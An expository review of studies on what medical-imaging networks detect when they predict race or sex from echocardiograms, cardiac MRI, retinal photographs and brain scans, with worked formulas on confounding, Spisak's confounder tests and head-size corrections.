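To test how much race prediction depends on who is in the dataset, Duffy and colleagues built deliberately skewed training sets. They reduced race to White and non-White, split age at 65, and kept the size of the training set constant. With a skew of 0.5, half of each racial group were men. With a skew of 0.8, men made up 80% of the White patients and 20% of the non-White patients. With a skew of 1.0, every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman. They did the same with age in place of sex, then predicted sex or age while varying the racial mix.

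The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 and rose with the skew. The AUROC for sex stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 whatever the racial mix, and the AUROC for age stayed between 0.80 and 0.84.

A short calculation shows why a sampling artefact behaves this way. Suppose that a network sees nothing of race and can only detect sex, with an AUROC of A. Let p be the share of men among the White patients and q the share among the others. Take a random White patient and a random patient from the other group. If the first is a man and the second a woman, the network ranks them correctly with probability A. If the sexes are the other way round, it does so with probability 1 − A, and if both have the same sex, it has an even chance. Adding up these cases gives

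AUROC for race = 0.5 + (p − q)(A − 0.5).

A network that detects only sex, with an AUROC of 0.84, would have an AUROC for race of 0.50 at a skew of 0.5, 0.70 at a skew of 0.8, and 0.84 at a skew of 1.0. A signal from race itself would remain at a skew of 0.5, where the sexes are balanced across racial groups. When Duffy and colleagues matched the sexes, the AUROC for identifying White patients was 0.57. The AUROC for predicting sex stayed above 0.80 when race could not serve as a proxy for sex.

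At the other end of the range, a skew of 1.0, predicting race and predicting sex are the same task, because both mean separating White men from non-White women. The two scores must therefore be equal, so they provide no information about race. The p and q in the formula must describe the test patients, because a network that detects only sex will score 0.50 for race on a test set where p equals q, however skewed its training data. The rise to 0.85 therefore implies that Duffy and colleagues skewed their test patients too.

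The experiment shows that a network can exploit a skew, but a skew in sex explains very little of the original scores. In the real Cedars-Sinai data, men made up 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients. By the formula, that difference alone would give an AUROC of only 0.515. Matching the sexes lowered the score for White patients slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57.

Duffy and colleagues suspect that disease explains much of the rest. Chronic kidney disease, for example, was recorded in 41% of Black patients and 25% of White patients, and high blood pressure in 71% and 60%. A simple model given these and other diagnoses, along with age and sex, separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the network trained on videos. Similar scores do not prove that the two used the same information, though. A stricter check would test whether the network can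 still recognise race among patients with the same diagnoses.

If disease explains the signal, the signal is more than a sampling artefact. High blood pressure thickens the heart muscle, and its frequency may differ between racial groups in the population as well as in the dataset. Duffy and colleagues attribute such differences to social conditions and structural racism. This is the case-mix route, and rebalancing a training set for sex and age does not remove it.

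The study also cannot rule out equipment as an explanation, because the same make and model of ultrasound machine was the most common at both hospitals.

These questions will be hard to settle with public data. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, examined six open collections. In those that recorded race, at least 40% of patients were White and no other racial group made up more than 20%. One collection, from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, has only 27 labelled scans from Black patients. When Feeney and colleagues measured how accurately a published model graded narrowing of the aortic valve in those patients, the confidence interval ran from 0% to 100%. The case mix in this collection also differs by race, with significant narrowing in 54% of scans from White patients and 33% of scans from Black patients.

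### Testing a model for a confounder

Changing the training mix requires training a new network for each mix. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposes tests that need only a trained model's predictions. Let y be the true label, ŷ the model's prediction and c the suspected confounder.

A correlation between a model's predictions ŷ and a confounder c does not prove that the model uses the confounder. If the Black patients in a dataset are younger on average, a perfect race classifier's predictions will correlate with age even if the classifier does not use age. Spisak therefore compares patients who share a label or a confounder value. In the two null hypotheses below, ⟂ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

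- *Partial confounder test*, ŷ ⟂ c | y: among patients with the same true label, the prediction is unrelated to the confounder. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the model's predictions depend on the confounder beyond what the label explains.
- *Full confounder test*, ŷ ⟂ y | c: among patients with the same value of the confounder, the prediction is unrelated to the true label. Rejecting this one means that the confounder cannot account for all of the model's success.

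In the invented example of two hospitals, the network can detect only which hospital an image came from. Women from hospital A get higher scores than women from hospital B, so the partial test detects the confounder. All patients within a hospital get the same score, so the full test finds nothing beyond the confounder.

To run the partial test, Spisak first estimates q(c | y), the probability of each confounder value given the label. A computer then shuffles the confounder values among the patients, typically 1,000 times, by swapping them between pairs. For patients i and j, the odds of a swap are

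q(cⱼ | yᵢ) q(cᵢ | yⱼ) / [q(cᵢ | yᵢ) q(cⱼ | yⱼ)].

This rule makes swaps that preserve the link between confounder and label more likely, while the shuffling breaks any further link between the confounder and the predictions. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the confounder explains at least as much of the variation in the predictions as it does in the real data. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 patients, the test detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when it explained about 4% of this variation. With 100 patients, the confounder had to explain about 12% for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time.

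For the echocardiogram networks, y would be race and c would be sex. The partial test would check whether men get higher "White" scores than women of the same race. The full test would check whether the network can still separate the races within each sex. Neither test works at a skew of 1.0, because no racial group then contains both sexes.

Both tests need a recorded confounder, and neither can distinguish a biological variable, such as body size, from a technical one, such as the scanner. Failing to reject the full test's null hypothesis, that a model relies entirely on the confounder, is also only weak evidence that it does. In a preprint, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021), Spisak used regression to remove the effect of head motion from brain scans before training a model to predict autism. The model's AUROC was 0.59, and the full test gave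 a p-value of 0.1, which suggested that motion might still drive the model almost completely. The published article reports an AUROC of 0.69 after the same type of correction, with no detectable motion bias, and leaves the full test out of its worked examples.

### A race gap in outlining the heart

The work on heart MRI began with a difference in accuracy. Doctors use these scans to measure how much blood the heart pumps, which requires an outline of its chambers and muscle in each image. Drawing the outlines is called segmentation, and networks now do much of it. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Dice score, which compares the network's region P with the region R that an expert drew:

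Dice = 2 × (area shared by P and R) / (area of P + area of R).

A score of 1 means that the regions are identical, and 0 that they do not overlap.

In *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022), Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues trained a standard segmentation network on 4,410 healthy volunteers from the UK Biobank, 81% of them White, and tested it on another 1,250. The table also gives the average error in the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat.

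| Group | Test volunteers | Dice score | Error in ejection fraction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,025 | 0.924 | 2.1 |
| Asian | 83 | 0.883 | 4.0 |
| Black | 47 | 0.860 | 3.3 |
| Mixed | 34 | 0.845 | 4.1 |
| Chinese | 27 | 0.838 | 4.7 |

The training set had nearly equal numbers of men and women, and their Dice scores were almost identical. Adjusting for age, body size, blood pressure, heart volumes and other risk factors did not narrow the racial gap. Adjusting for the centre that drew the expert outlines did not narrow it either, although the centre mattered more than most of the other factors.

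The errors could affect diagnosis. Puyol-Antón and colleagues trained a second network on data that also included patients with diseased heart muscle, then used it to sort 150 such patients by ejection fraction. It put 4 of the 107 White patients on the wrong side of the 40% threshold for the most severe category, compared with 10 of the 43 patients from minority groups. The numbers are small, and five of those ten errors came from one group of 11 patients.

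Puyol-Antón and colleagues attribute the gap to racial imbalance in the training data, partly because the gap was much smaller in their earlier work, which used a smaller, racially balanced training set. But imbalance can cause a gap only if the groups' scans differ in a way that affects the network. That difference could be in the heart or elsewhere in the image.

### Where race is visible in the scan

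Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, looked for this difference in 218 Black and 218 White volunteers from the UK Biobank, matched by age and sex. All scans came from one site and one scanner model, which removes the most obvious acquisition differences. The team trained networks to classify race from a single slice through the heart and surrounding chest. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

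| What the network saw | Accuracy for race |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.959 |
| Whole image with the heart blurred | 0.913 |
| Expert outlines of the heart only | 0.742 |
| Image cropped to the heart | 0.554 |

Blurring the heart barely changed how accurately the network predicted race, but removing everything around the heart reduced accuracy to near chance. Most of the information about race must therefore lie outside the heart.

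To narrow down the location, Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that turns the gradients in a network's last convolutional layer into a heatmap of the regions that most affect its output. The heatmap peaked in the heart in only 6% of the test images, in other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%, and on image artefacts in 50%. These artefacts can include ghosting, in which skin and fat reappear as faint echoes across the picture. Ghosting is hard to classify as either a physiological or an acquisition signal, because the scanner produces the echoes from the patient's own tissue.

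Lee and colleagues conclude that differences in body fat are the likely source. Their evidence for fat is weaker than their evidence for a location outside the heart, because it rests on the heatmaps, half of which point to artefacts. By chance, the White volunteers were also scanned in earlier years, and small changes in the scanning protocol could have altered the artefacts. When the team matched the groups by scan year, the segmentation gap stayed the same. They don't report matching by year for the race classifiers, so some of the 0.959 could reflect the date of the scan.

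Hearts may still contain information about race despite the low score after cropping. A cropped image contains the heart's edges, yet the outlines alone gave a better score, 0.742. The outlines kept their position in the full frame, which cropping removes, so the extra information may be where the heart sits in the chest. The cropped images may also have been too small for the network to learn from them well. The preprint *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR segmentation* (2024) mentions in its supplement a weakness in the comparison between outlines and images. The networks that saw images had already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, while the one that saw only outlines started from scratch.

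Lee and colleagues report that accuracy for race also fell to 0.554 when they matched the groups by body-mass index (BMI) as well as age, which is hard to believe. Average BMI was 28.6 in the Black group and 26.9 in the White group, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. BMI alone would separate the groups with an AUROC of only about 0.60, by the formula given earlier for normally distributed traits. Matching on such a weak predictor should not reduce an accuracy of 0.959 almost to chance, and it did not do so on chest X-rays. The 0.554 is identical to the figure for cropped images, so it may be a copying error.

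The MRI results help explain the low ultrasound scores. Ultrasound images show mostly the heart and little of the surrounding fat, and the networks trained at Cedars-Sinai did about as poorly as the network given only cropped MRI scans. The Stanford scores of 0.71 to 0.74 fit this explanation less well.

### What cropping did to the segmentation gap

Lee and colleagues found that segmentation networks encode race even though the task doesn't require it. They trained five networks on different mixes of volunteers, from all Black to all White, and ran test images through each encoder. A logistic regression on a compressed version of the representations identified race with about 95% accuracy for all five networks.

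Lee and colleagues regard this encoding as a likely cause of the accuracy gap. It cannot be the whole cause, because the encoding was equally strong for every training mix, while the gap depends on the mix.

Cropping the images to the heart before training narrowed the gap but did not close it. A follow-up, *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), reports results for a training set of 4,221 White and 15 Black volunteers. It also tests oversampling, which shows the network the 15 Black volunteers so often that they make up half of every training batch.

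| Training method | Dice score, White | Dice score, Black |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Cropped images | 0.917 | 0.888 |
| Full images with oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Cropped images with oversampling | 0.906 | 0.914 |

Cropping removed slightly less than half of the gap. Oversampling removed nearly all of it without removing anything from the images, so the race signal evidently caused the gap in combination with the shortage of Black volunteers.

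*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), a study of segmentation errors, describes the original finding as a network using background fat to help outline the heart. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the heatmaps came from the race classifiers and cannot show which parts of the image the segmentation networks used. Cropping is a more direct test, but it removes muscle, bone, lungs and artefacts along with the fat.

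Even so, fat under the skin is physiological but irrelevant to the task. It would show up in scans at any hospital, but the edge of the left ventricle is in the same place whether the fat around the chest is thick or thin. Removing the fat signal should therefore not reduce accuracy, and accuracy in fact rose for both groups. Thickened heart muscle is also physiological and may also be more common in one group, but it is information required for diagnosing heart disease. Attempts to crop breast tissue out of chest X-rays rest on the same reasoning.

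Part of the improvement may simply have come from how Lee and colleagues placed the crop. They used the expert outlines, which gave the network the heart's rough location. A hospital would have no such outlines for a new patient, so they also built a two-stage version in which one network finds the heart and a second outlines it in the cropped image. In a test on 30 White and 54 Black patients at St Thomas' Hospital in London, this version raised the Dice score from 0.886 to 0.917 for White patients and from 0.879 to 0.903 for Black patients.

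The network trained on full images had almost no racial gap at St Thomas' to begin with, even though its training data included only 15 Black volunteers and the scans still showed the fat. The test was small and used only images of the heart when it is relaxed and fullest between beats. But if the result holds up, part of the gap in the UK Biobank must come from something specific to that dataset other than race or body fat.

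## Sex in photographs of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye through the pupil. Its brightest feature is the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the blood vessels of the retina fan out. The macula lies to one side, with the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, at its centre. The choroid, a second layer of vessels behind the retina, shows through more in some eyes than in others. Ophthalmologists have examined these structures since the mid-1800s but never learned to tell men's eyes from women's. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of 284,335 patients and predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97. The study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018 and led researchers to look for what made the prediction possible.

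The score was the same in two very different groups. The first was 12,026 UK Biobank volunteers, 90% of them White, all photographed with one camera model. The second was 999 mostly Hispanic patients of EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, photographed with several kinds of camera. Both sources also supplied training images, so this did not test the model on images from a new source. Still, a quirk of one clinic's equipment is unlikely to explain both results.

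Other teams' scores vary widely. Jones and Glocker reached 0.64 and Munk and colleagues reached 0.80, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) reached 0.96 in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, with only 3,000 people from the Qatar Biobank. The photographs all came from one site and one type of camera, so the uniformity of the images may matter as much as their number.

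Poplin and colleagues used heatmaps to look for the source of the signal. Three ophthalmologists judged 100 maps for each predicted trait without knowing which trait it was. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the vessels in 71%. The maps came from smaller networks than the one that scored 0.97. They also show only where the sexes may differ, not how.

### Eyes with disease at the fovea

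In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues repeated the experiment without writing any code. They gave 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. The network had an AUROC of 0.93 on Biobank photographs from a later period. They then tested it at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, a specialist centre where many patients have eye disease.

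| Photographs | Number | Sex correct |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 1,287 | 86.5% |
| Moorfields, all | 252 | 78.6% |
| Moorfields, no disease at the fovea | 144 | 85.4% |
| Moorfields, disease at the fovea | 108 | 69.4% |

The overall drop of eight points could mean that the network relied on something peculiar to the Biobank, such as its camera, since Moorfields used a different one, or that the eyes themselves were different. In the Moorfields photographs without foveal disease, accuracy was about one point below the Biobank figure. Foveal disease affected 43% of the Moorfields sample and lowered accuracy by 16 points, which accounts for about seven of the eight points. Case mix therefore explains most of the drop. However, the group without foveal disease had only 144 photographs, so its accuracy has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the camera may have had a modest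 effect too.

This comparison of eyes with and without foveal disease is less confounded than many, because men and women had the disease equally often and age did not affect accuracy. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea is important for recognising sex. The drop in accuracy suggests that much of the signal lies in the retina, since damage to the fovea would not normally remove a signal that came from the camera. It is weaker evidence for the fovea in particular. Biobank volunteers are mostly healthy, so the network had little training on diseased retinas and might do worse on them wherever the damage was. Diseases that reach the fovea often affect the rest of the retina as well. Comparing these eyes with eyes that have disease only outside the fovea would help, but Korot and colleagues did not do so. Accuracy in eyes with foveal disease was still 69.4%, well above chance, so some of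 the signal must survive the disease.

Another result is harder to explain by anatomy. Specialists had rejected 714 Biobank photographs as too poor to grade, yet the network identified sex correctly in 77.0% of them. To pass, a photograph had to be sharp enough to show tiny bulges in the capillaries, so a rejected one might still show the optic disc. It might also contain a cue from outside the retina. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, mention a half-joking suggestion among ophthalmologists that networks detect mascara or eyelashes.

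### The optic disc

*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used data with fewer possible confounds. The 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults came from a study in Singapore that invited random samples of Malay, Indian and Chinese residents and used one camera model. About three quarters of those invited took part. The AUROC for predicting sex was 0.87 for single photographs and 0.94 when the researchers combined each person's photographs.

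Betzler and colleagues trained separate networks to predict sex from three views of the retina. For people under 65, the AUROC was 0.91 for views centred on the optic disc, 0.89 for views centred on the macula and 0.85 for views further out. For older people, it was 0.86, 0.83 and 0.76. On the 649 outer views that did not show the disc at all, it fell to 0.69. Betzler and colleagues conclude that the disc is the main source of information about sex. But the outer views also had half as many training images as the others, and leaving out the disc also leaves out the place where the large vessels branch. Framing may matter as well. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports that the size of the field of view and the position of the retina in the frame change the results of pretrained networks.

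Betzler and colleagues describe an experiment from *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction* (Kim, Noh and colleagues, 2020) in which painting over either the fovea or the vessels also lowered the AUROC for sex. The disc, the vessels and the fovea evidently all contribute to the prediction.

The Singapore networks predicted sex less accurately in Indian participants. On images centred on the optic disc, the AUROC was 0.88 for Indian participants and 0.91 for both Malay and Chinese participants. Each group supplied about a third of the examinations, so a shortage of training data, which might explain such a gap in heart MRI, cannot explain this one. Betzler and colleagues did not match the groups for age or eye disease, and a difference in either could be the cause.

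Dieck and colleagues tested a genetic explanation. Women usually have two X chromosomes and switch one off at random in each cell, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so a network that relied on the patchwork should classify them as men. The study's network classified 33 of 36 photographs from these women as female. This counts against the patchwork explanation, but the network could still have relied on a confound such as mascara.

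### A sex index from measurements

A group at Kagoshima University in Japan worked from features that doctors already knew how to measure. In 2020, their measurements of vessel angles, disc shape and colour gave an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, describe a version for people aged 40 and over on the island of Kumejima, based on 838 men and 815 women with healthy eyes. It uses 42 measurements:

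- the average red, green and blue brightness at nine spots, and the red share of the total at each spot, R/(R + G + B);
- the angles of four major vessels;
- the angle of the line from the disc to the fovea;
- the shortest diameter of the disc divided by its longest.

A logistic regression turns these numbers into an index from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The regression has the same form as a probe, but its training also penalises large coefficients, in proportion to the sum of their squares, which keeps it from fitting chance patterns.

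The index averaged 0.35 in men and 0.64 in women, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group. Yamashita and colleagues report that it is 80.4% accurate, but that figure appears to be an AUROC. Two normal distributions with these averages and standard deviations would give an AUROC of 0.81, and the best cut-off would classify 74% of people correctly.

The 42 measurements' AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to d² = 1.5 under the formula for combining independent proxies, and Poplin's 0.97 corresponds to d² = 7.1. The measurements therefore provide about a fifth of the network's separation in d², although the comparison is rough because the populations differ.

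Women's optic discs were more oval than men's, their vessels were closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc was greener. The differences in shape are probably physiological, because a camera setting cannot easily change the angle between two vessels. Colour is more ambiguous, since it depends on pigment and the choroid but also on the flash and the exposure. Dieck and colleagues evened out the colours of their photographs before training, and their network still identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. They confirmed that vessel angles differ between the sexes but found no difference in colour, which they attribute to their processing. Knowing about the angles helps people very little, as 210 people averaged 54% correct in an online quiz after a tutorial and 50 practice photographs. Ophthalmologists did no better than the others.

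Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, criticise the original Kagoshima study for testing about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about two of 40 would appear significant by chance. They used a neural network's heatmaps to identify possible differences, narrowed the list using 100 photographs of healthy eyes, and tested the remaining differences on 400 others. On average, men had a darker area around the optic disc and more branches in their blood vessels. The largest difference, in the number of branching points, was 0.3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.58. Reaching 0.97 would take about 79 independent features of that strength.

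The best evidence that the measured sex signal comes from the body is that it strengthens as children get older. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, photographed 109 pupils at one school every year. The AUROC was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. With so few children, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.11, so the early dip means little. But the later rise coincides with the start of puberty, and equipment is unlikely to explain it because the boys and girls attended the same school and took part in the same annual photography.

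### Height, eye length and disease

The Kumejima data also show that a larger body does not make a retina look more male. Taller people had more masculine retinas overall, with a correlation of −0.40 between height and the index, but the correlation was close to zero within each sex (0.01 for men and −0.04 for women). The men were 12.6 cm taller on average and had a lower index, and these two differences alone would produce an overall correlation of about −0.38.

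Eye length is a mediator (sex → eye length → image), so its contribution belongs to the bodily signal. Men's eyes were 0.43 mm longer on average, and within each sex, longer eyes had a slightly more masculine index, with correlations of −0.12 for men and −0.13 for women. If the relation is linear, the difference in length accounts for only about 5% of the gap in the index between men and women.

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, made the same kind of comparison for smoking and disease. Smokers averaged 0.39 on the index and non-smokers 0.57, but 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women. The difference disappeared within each sex. Women with high blood pressure had a more feminine index than other women (0.68 against 0.63), as did women with diabetes (0.74 against 0.64), though the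 diabetes result rests on 27 women. In a regression that included age, sex, smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes, only sex was significantly related to the index. Differences in smoking and disease between men and women are thus a poor explanation for the sex signal in this group.

### Editing one feature at a time

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a network to find candidate features, rather than measuring only those that someone had already thought of. They trained a classifier on UK Biobank photographs, which recognised sex with an AUROC of 0.94, and then trained an image generator to redraw the same photographs. The training penalised the generator if a redrawn image looked different from the original or changed the classifier's output, so the generator had to preserve whatever the classifier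 relied on.

The generator has thousands of internal controls, each of which changes some aspect of the picture. A program moved one control at a time up and down by four standard deviations and recorded how the classifier's output changed across 1,000 images. It kept controls that often shifted the predicted probability by more than 0.15 in a consistent direction, leaving about ten per classifier. A specialist picked the clearest of these. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then watched animations of each change and discussed what it showed and why it might be linked to the label.

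In photographs of the outside of the eye, thicker eyeliner made a classifier more likely to predict both low haemoglobin and that the patient was a woman. Women have low haemoglobin more often and wear more eyeliner, so the panel could easily judge the eyeliner to be a confounder.

Lang and colleagues report one feature linked to sex in fundus photographs: making the vessels of the choroid more visible raised the predicted probability that the patient was male. The panel noted that earlier research suggested the opposite, and suspected that short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in this dataset. Elsewhere, the paper lists the sex result among its physiologically plausible discoveries, so it does not settle whether the feature reflects biology or a dataset confound.

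Other studies make it less likely that the difference is peculiar to the Biobank. The Kagoshima group also found that the choroid showed through more in men, and Delavari and colleagues found a darker area around the disc in men in Vancouver. Short-sighted eyes tend to be long, and men's eyes were longer on Kumejima too. If men's eyes are longer in the general population, a difference that follows from eye length is physiological, even if the dataset does not include eye length.

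The method shows that the classifier responds to a feature, but not how much of the 0.94 depends on it. Choosing the clearest animations also favours features that people can describe. The panel's explanations are hypotheses that need checking. For example, in a classifier for race in chest X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. The collarbone tends to appear higher in anteroposterior views. The panel expected Black patients to have more of these views because they are hospitalised more often, which would have made a higher collarbone raise the probability. In the dataset, however, 69% of Black patients' images were anteroposterior, compared with 76% of White patients'.

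### Heart risk or age and sex?

Predicting sex from a photograph of the retina has no medical use in itself, but it complicates the useful task of predicting cardiovascular risk. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict who would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. They compared it with SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, and with simple models based on recorded traits.

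| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.57 |
| Age | 0.66 |
| Photograph | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, blood pressure, body-mass index and smoking | 0.72 |
| The same five traits and the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE | 0.72 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 |

The photograph predicted events better than age alone or sex alone. But Poplin's networks could estimate age to within 3.3 years and recognise sex almost perfectly, so combining the two could account for much of the photograph's AUROC of 0.70. Poplin and colleagues do not report a model that uses only age and sex, but if the two contribute independently, their separate scores imply a combined AUROC of roughly 0.67. That is within the photograph's confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.74, which is wide because only 105 of the test patients had an event, so the network may have added nothing to age and sex.

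The baseline for such a model is therefore a regression on age and sex together, tested on the same patients. Age and sex are easy to record, so a photograph is useful only if adding it to that regression improves predictions for new patients by more than chance would. To improve on current practice, it must also improve the predictions of a standard risk score, and here adding it to SCORE left the AUROC unchanged.

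Gerrits and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for traits other than heart attacks. Their networks predicted blood pressure and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, better than a linear regression on age and sex, but the regression predicted testosterone better. They then trained new networks on women only, on men only, and on a random half of the data to show the effect of a smaller training set. The table gives R², the share of the variation in a trait that the predictions explain.

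| Trait | All data | Random half | Women only | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| HbA1c | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The testosterone network had evidently learned to recognise sex and little else. The predictions of blood pressure and HbA1c did not lose accuracy in the same way, so they must depend on something besides sex, and part of that is age. When Gerrits and colleagues divided the test patients into four age groups, the original network's R² for systolic blood pressure was between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger groups, but only 0.04 in people over 50.

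## Sex in brain scans

Body size explains much of the sex signal in brain scans, though it explained almost none of it in retinal photographs. The usual measure is intracranial volume, the space inside the skull, which researchers treat as constant through adult life even as the brain shrinks with age. It averaged 1.53 litres in men and 1.34 litres in women among the 35,732 UK Biobank volunteers studied in *Intracranial volume* (Brzezinski-Rittner, Moqadam and colleagues, 2026).

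*Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences* (Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues, 2020) compared intracranial volume in 444 men and 444 women from the Human Connectome Project, an American collection of scans of healthy young adults. The averages were 1.86 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.91 by the formula used earlier for normally distributed traits. The best single cut-off would classify 82% of people correctly. Classifiers given only intracranial volume were about as accurate on held-out people from the same collection, and were 78% accurate on 342 people from an earlier study by the same team.

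### Correcting for head size

Sanchis-Segura and colleagues also measured the volume of grey matter in 116 brain regions. All 116 were larger in men. The researchers then compared four corrections, in which V is a region's volume and T the intracranial volume:

- *scaling*, in which software stretches every brain to the same overall size and keeps only the local differences;
- *proportions*, V / T;
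- *power-corrected proportions*, V / Tᵇ, where b is the slope of log V against log T;
- *residuals*, V − b(T − average T), where b is the slope of V against T.

They trained 12 kinds of classifier on each version of the data. The table gives average accuracy for sex.

| Information given to the classifiers | Same collection | Earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Head size only | about 82% | 78% |
| Regional volumes, uncorrected | over 80% | 74% |
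| Regional volumes, scaling or proportions | over 80% | about 66% |
| Regional volumes, power-corrected or residuals | about 60% | about 58% |

Scaling and proportions fail to remove the effect of head size because most regions do not grow in proportion to the head. Suppose a region grows as head size to the power 0.8. A man whose head is 14% larger than a woman's will have a region 11% larger, and dividing by head size will make it look 2.6% smaller than hers. The correction reverses the effect instead of removing it, and a classifier can use the reversed effect just as well. In real data, 76 regions still differed clearly between the sexes after division, and 64 of those now appeared larger in women.

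Matching men and women on head size avoids the need to model how brain regions scale with it. Wiersch, Hamdan and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias*, drew two samples of 1,614 people from ten cohorts. In the first sample, they matched each woman with a man of the same age from the same site. In the second, the man's head size also had to be within 3% of the woman's. They trained classifiers on grey matter volume at 77,779 points in the brain and tested them on 322 held-out people from each sample.

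| Training | Tested on people matched for age | Tested on people matched for age and head size |
|---|---|---|
| No further control for head size | 96.9% | 79.2% |
| Head size regressed out | 61.8% | 73.0% |
| Men and women of equal head size | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| Equal head size, and regressed out | 85.7% | 92.6% |

Although the scans had already been scaled, the classifier trained without further control for head size still tended to label large-headed women as men and small-headed men as women. The classifier trained on men and women matched for head size did not show this pattern.

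So does sex prediction fall to about 60% once head size is out of the way, or to about 90%? Much of the disagreement comes from the regression. Suppose a region's volume is β × head size + γ × sex, plus noise, so that γ is the difference between a man and a woman with equal heads. A line fitted to volume against head size, without regard to sex, absorbs part of γ, because head size is itself a good clue to sex. With equal numbers of men and women whose average head sizes are d standard deviations apart, the difference that survives is

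γ × (1 − r²), where r² = d² / (d² + 4).

When men and women differ in head size by d = 1.86, correcting for head size removes 46% of a sex difference that has nothing to do with head size. A measurement that identified everyone's sex perfectly before the correction would classify only 86% of people correctly after it.

The loss is worse in Wiersch's first sample. The t-statistic reported for head size implies a d of about 3.0, compared with 1.7 in the UK Biobank. The two samples came from one pool and could not overlap, so the matched sample probably took many of the large-headed women and small-headed men. The wide gap in head size inflates the 96.9%, since head size alone would identify sex correctly about 93% of the time. It also lowers the 61.8%, because even a perfect marker of sex could reach only 75% after the regression. On the same assumptions, 61.8% corresponds to roughly 86% among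 people with heads of equal size, which is close to the accuracy found with matching. The 60% of Sanchis-Segura and colleagues corresponds to only about 69%. Their classifiers used 116 regional volumes and trained on half as many people, so a good part of the remaining signal may lie in detail finer than whole regions.

Brzezinski-Rittner and colleagues tested the corrections against a much larger matched group of 5,647 women and 5,647 men, paired to within 0.02% on both head size and age. They estimated how each region differs by sex and changes with age, first in the matched group and then in an unmatched group after each correction. The best method put head size and sex in the same regression, which keeps the effects of sex from being attributed to head size, but every method left small errors. This regression estimates the average difference and doesn't produce a corrected scan that could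 be given to a classifier, so matching is usually better for auditing an encoder.

The choice of control can change a study's conclusions. An earlier study cited by Wiersch and colleagues correctly classified the sex assigned at birth of 93% to 95% of cisgender people but only 61.5% of transgender people, which seemed to suggest that transgender people's brains differ from those typical of their assigned sex. Wiersch's matched classifier scored 92% for cisgender and 90% for transgender people in a sample from Aachen, and 93% for both groups in one from Barcelona. A classifier that relies on head size would produce the earlier gap if the transgender participants in that study happened to have heads of intermediate size. But Wiersch's uncontrolled classifier also did well on the transgender participants from Aachen and Barcelona, whose head sizes were typical of their assigned sex, so testing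 the head-size explanation would require running the matched classifier on the earlier study's data.

### The dispute over what remains

Neuroscientists disagree about how much the brains of men and women differ once size is accounted for. *Remembering the null hypothesis when searching for brain sex differences* (Eliot, 2024) defends a 2021 review in which Eliot and colleagues covered 616 articles and found few reliable differences beyond size. Men's brains are about 11% larger, a smaller gap than for the heart (17%) or the lungs (23%), and the distributions of brain size for men and women overlap by 51%. With size controlled, the largest regional differences are about 2%.

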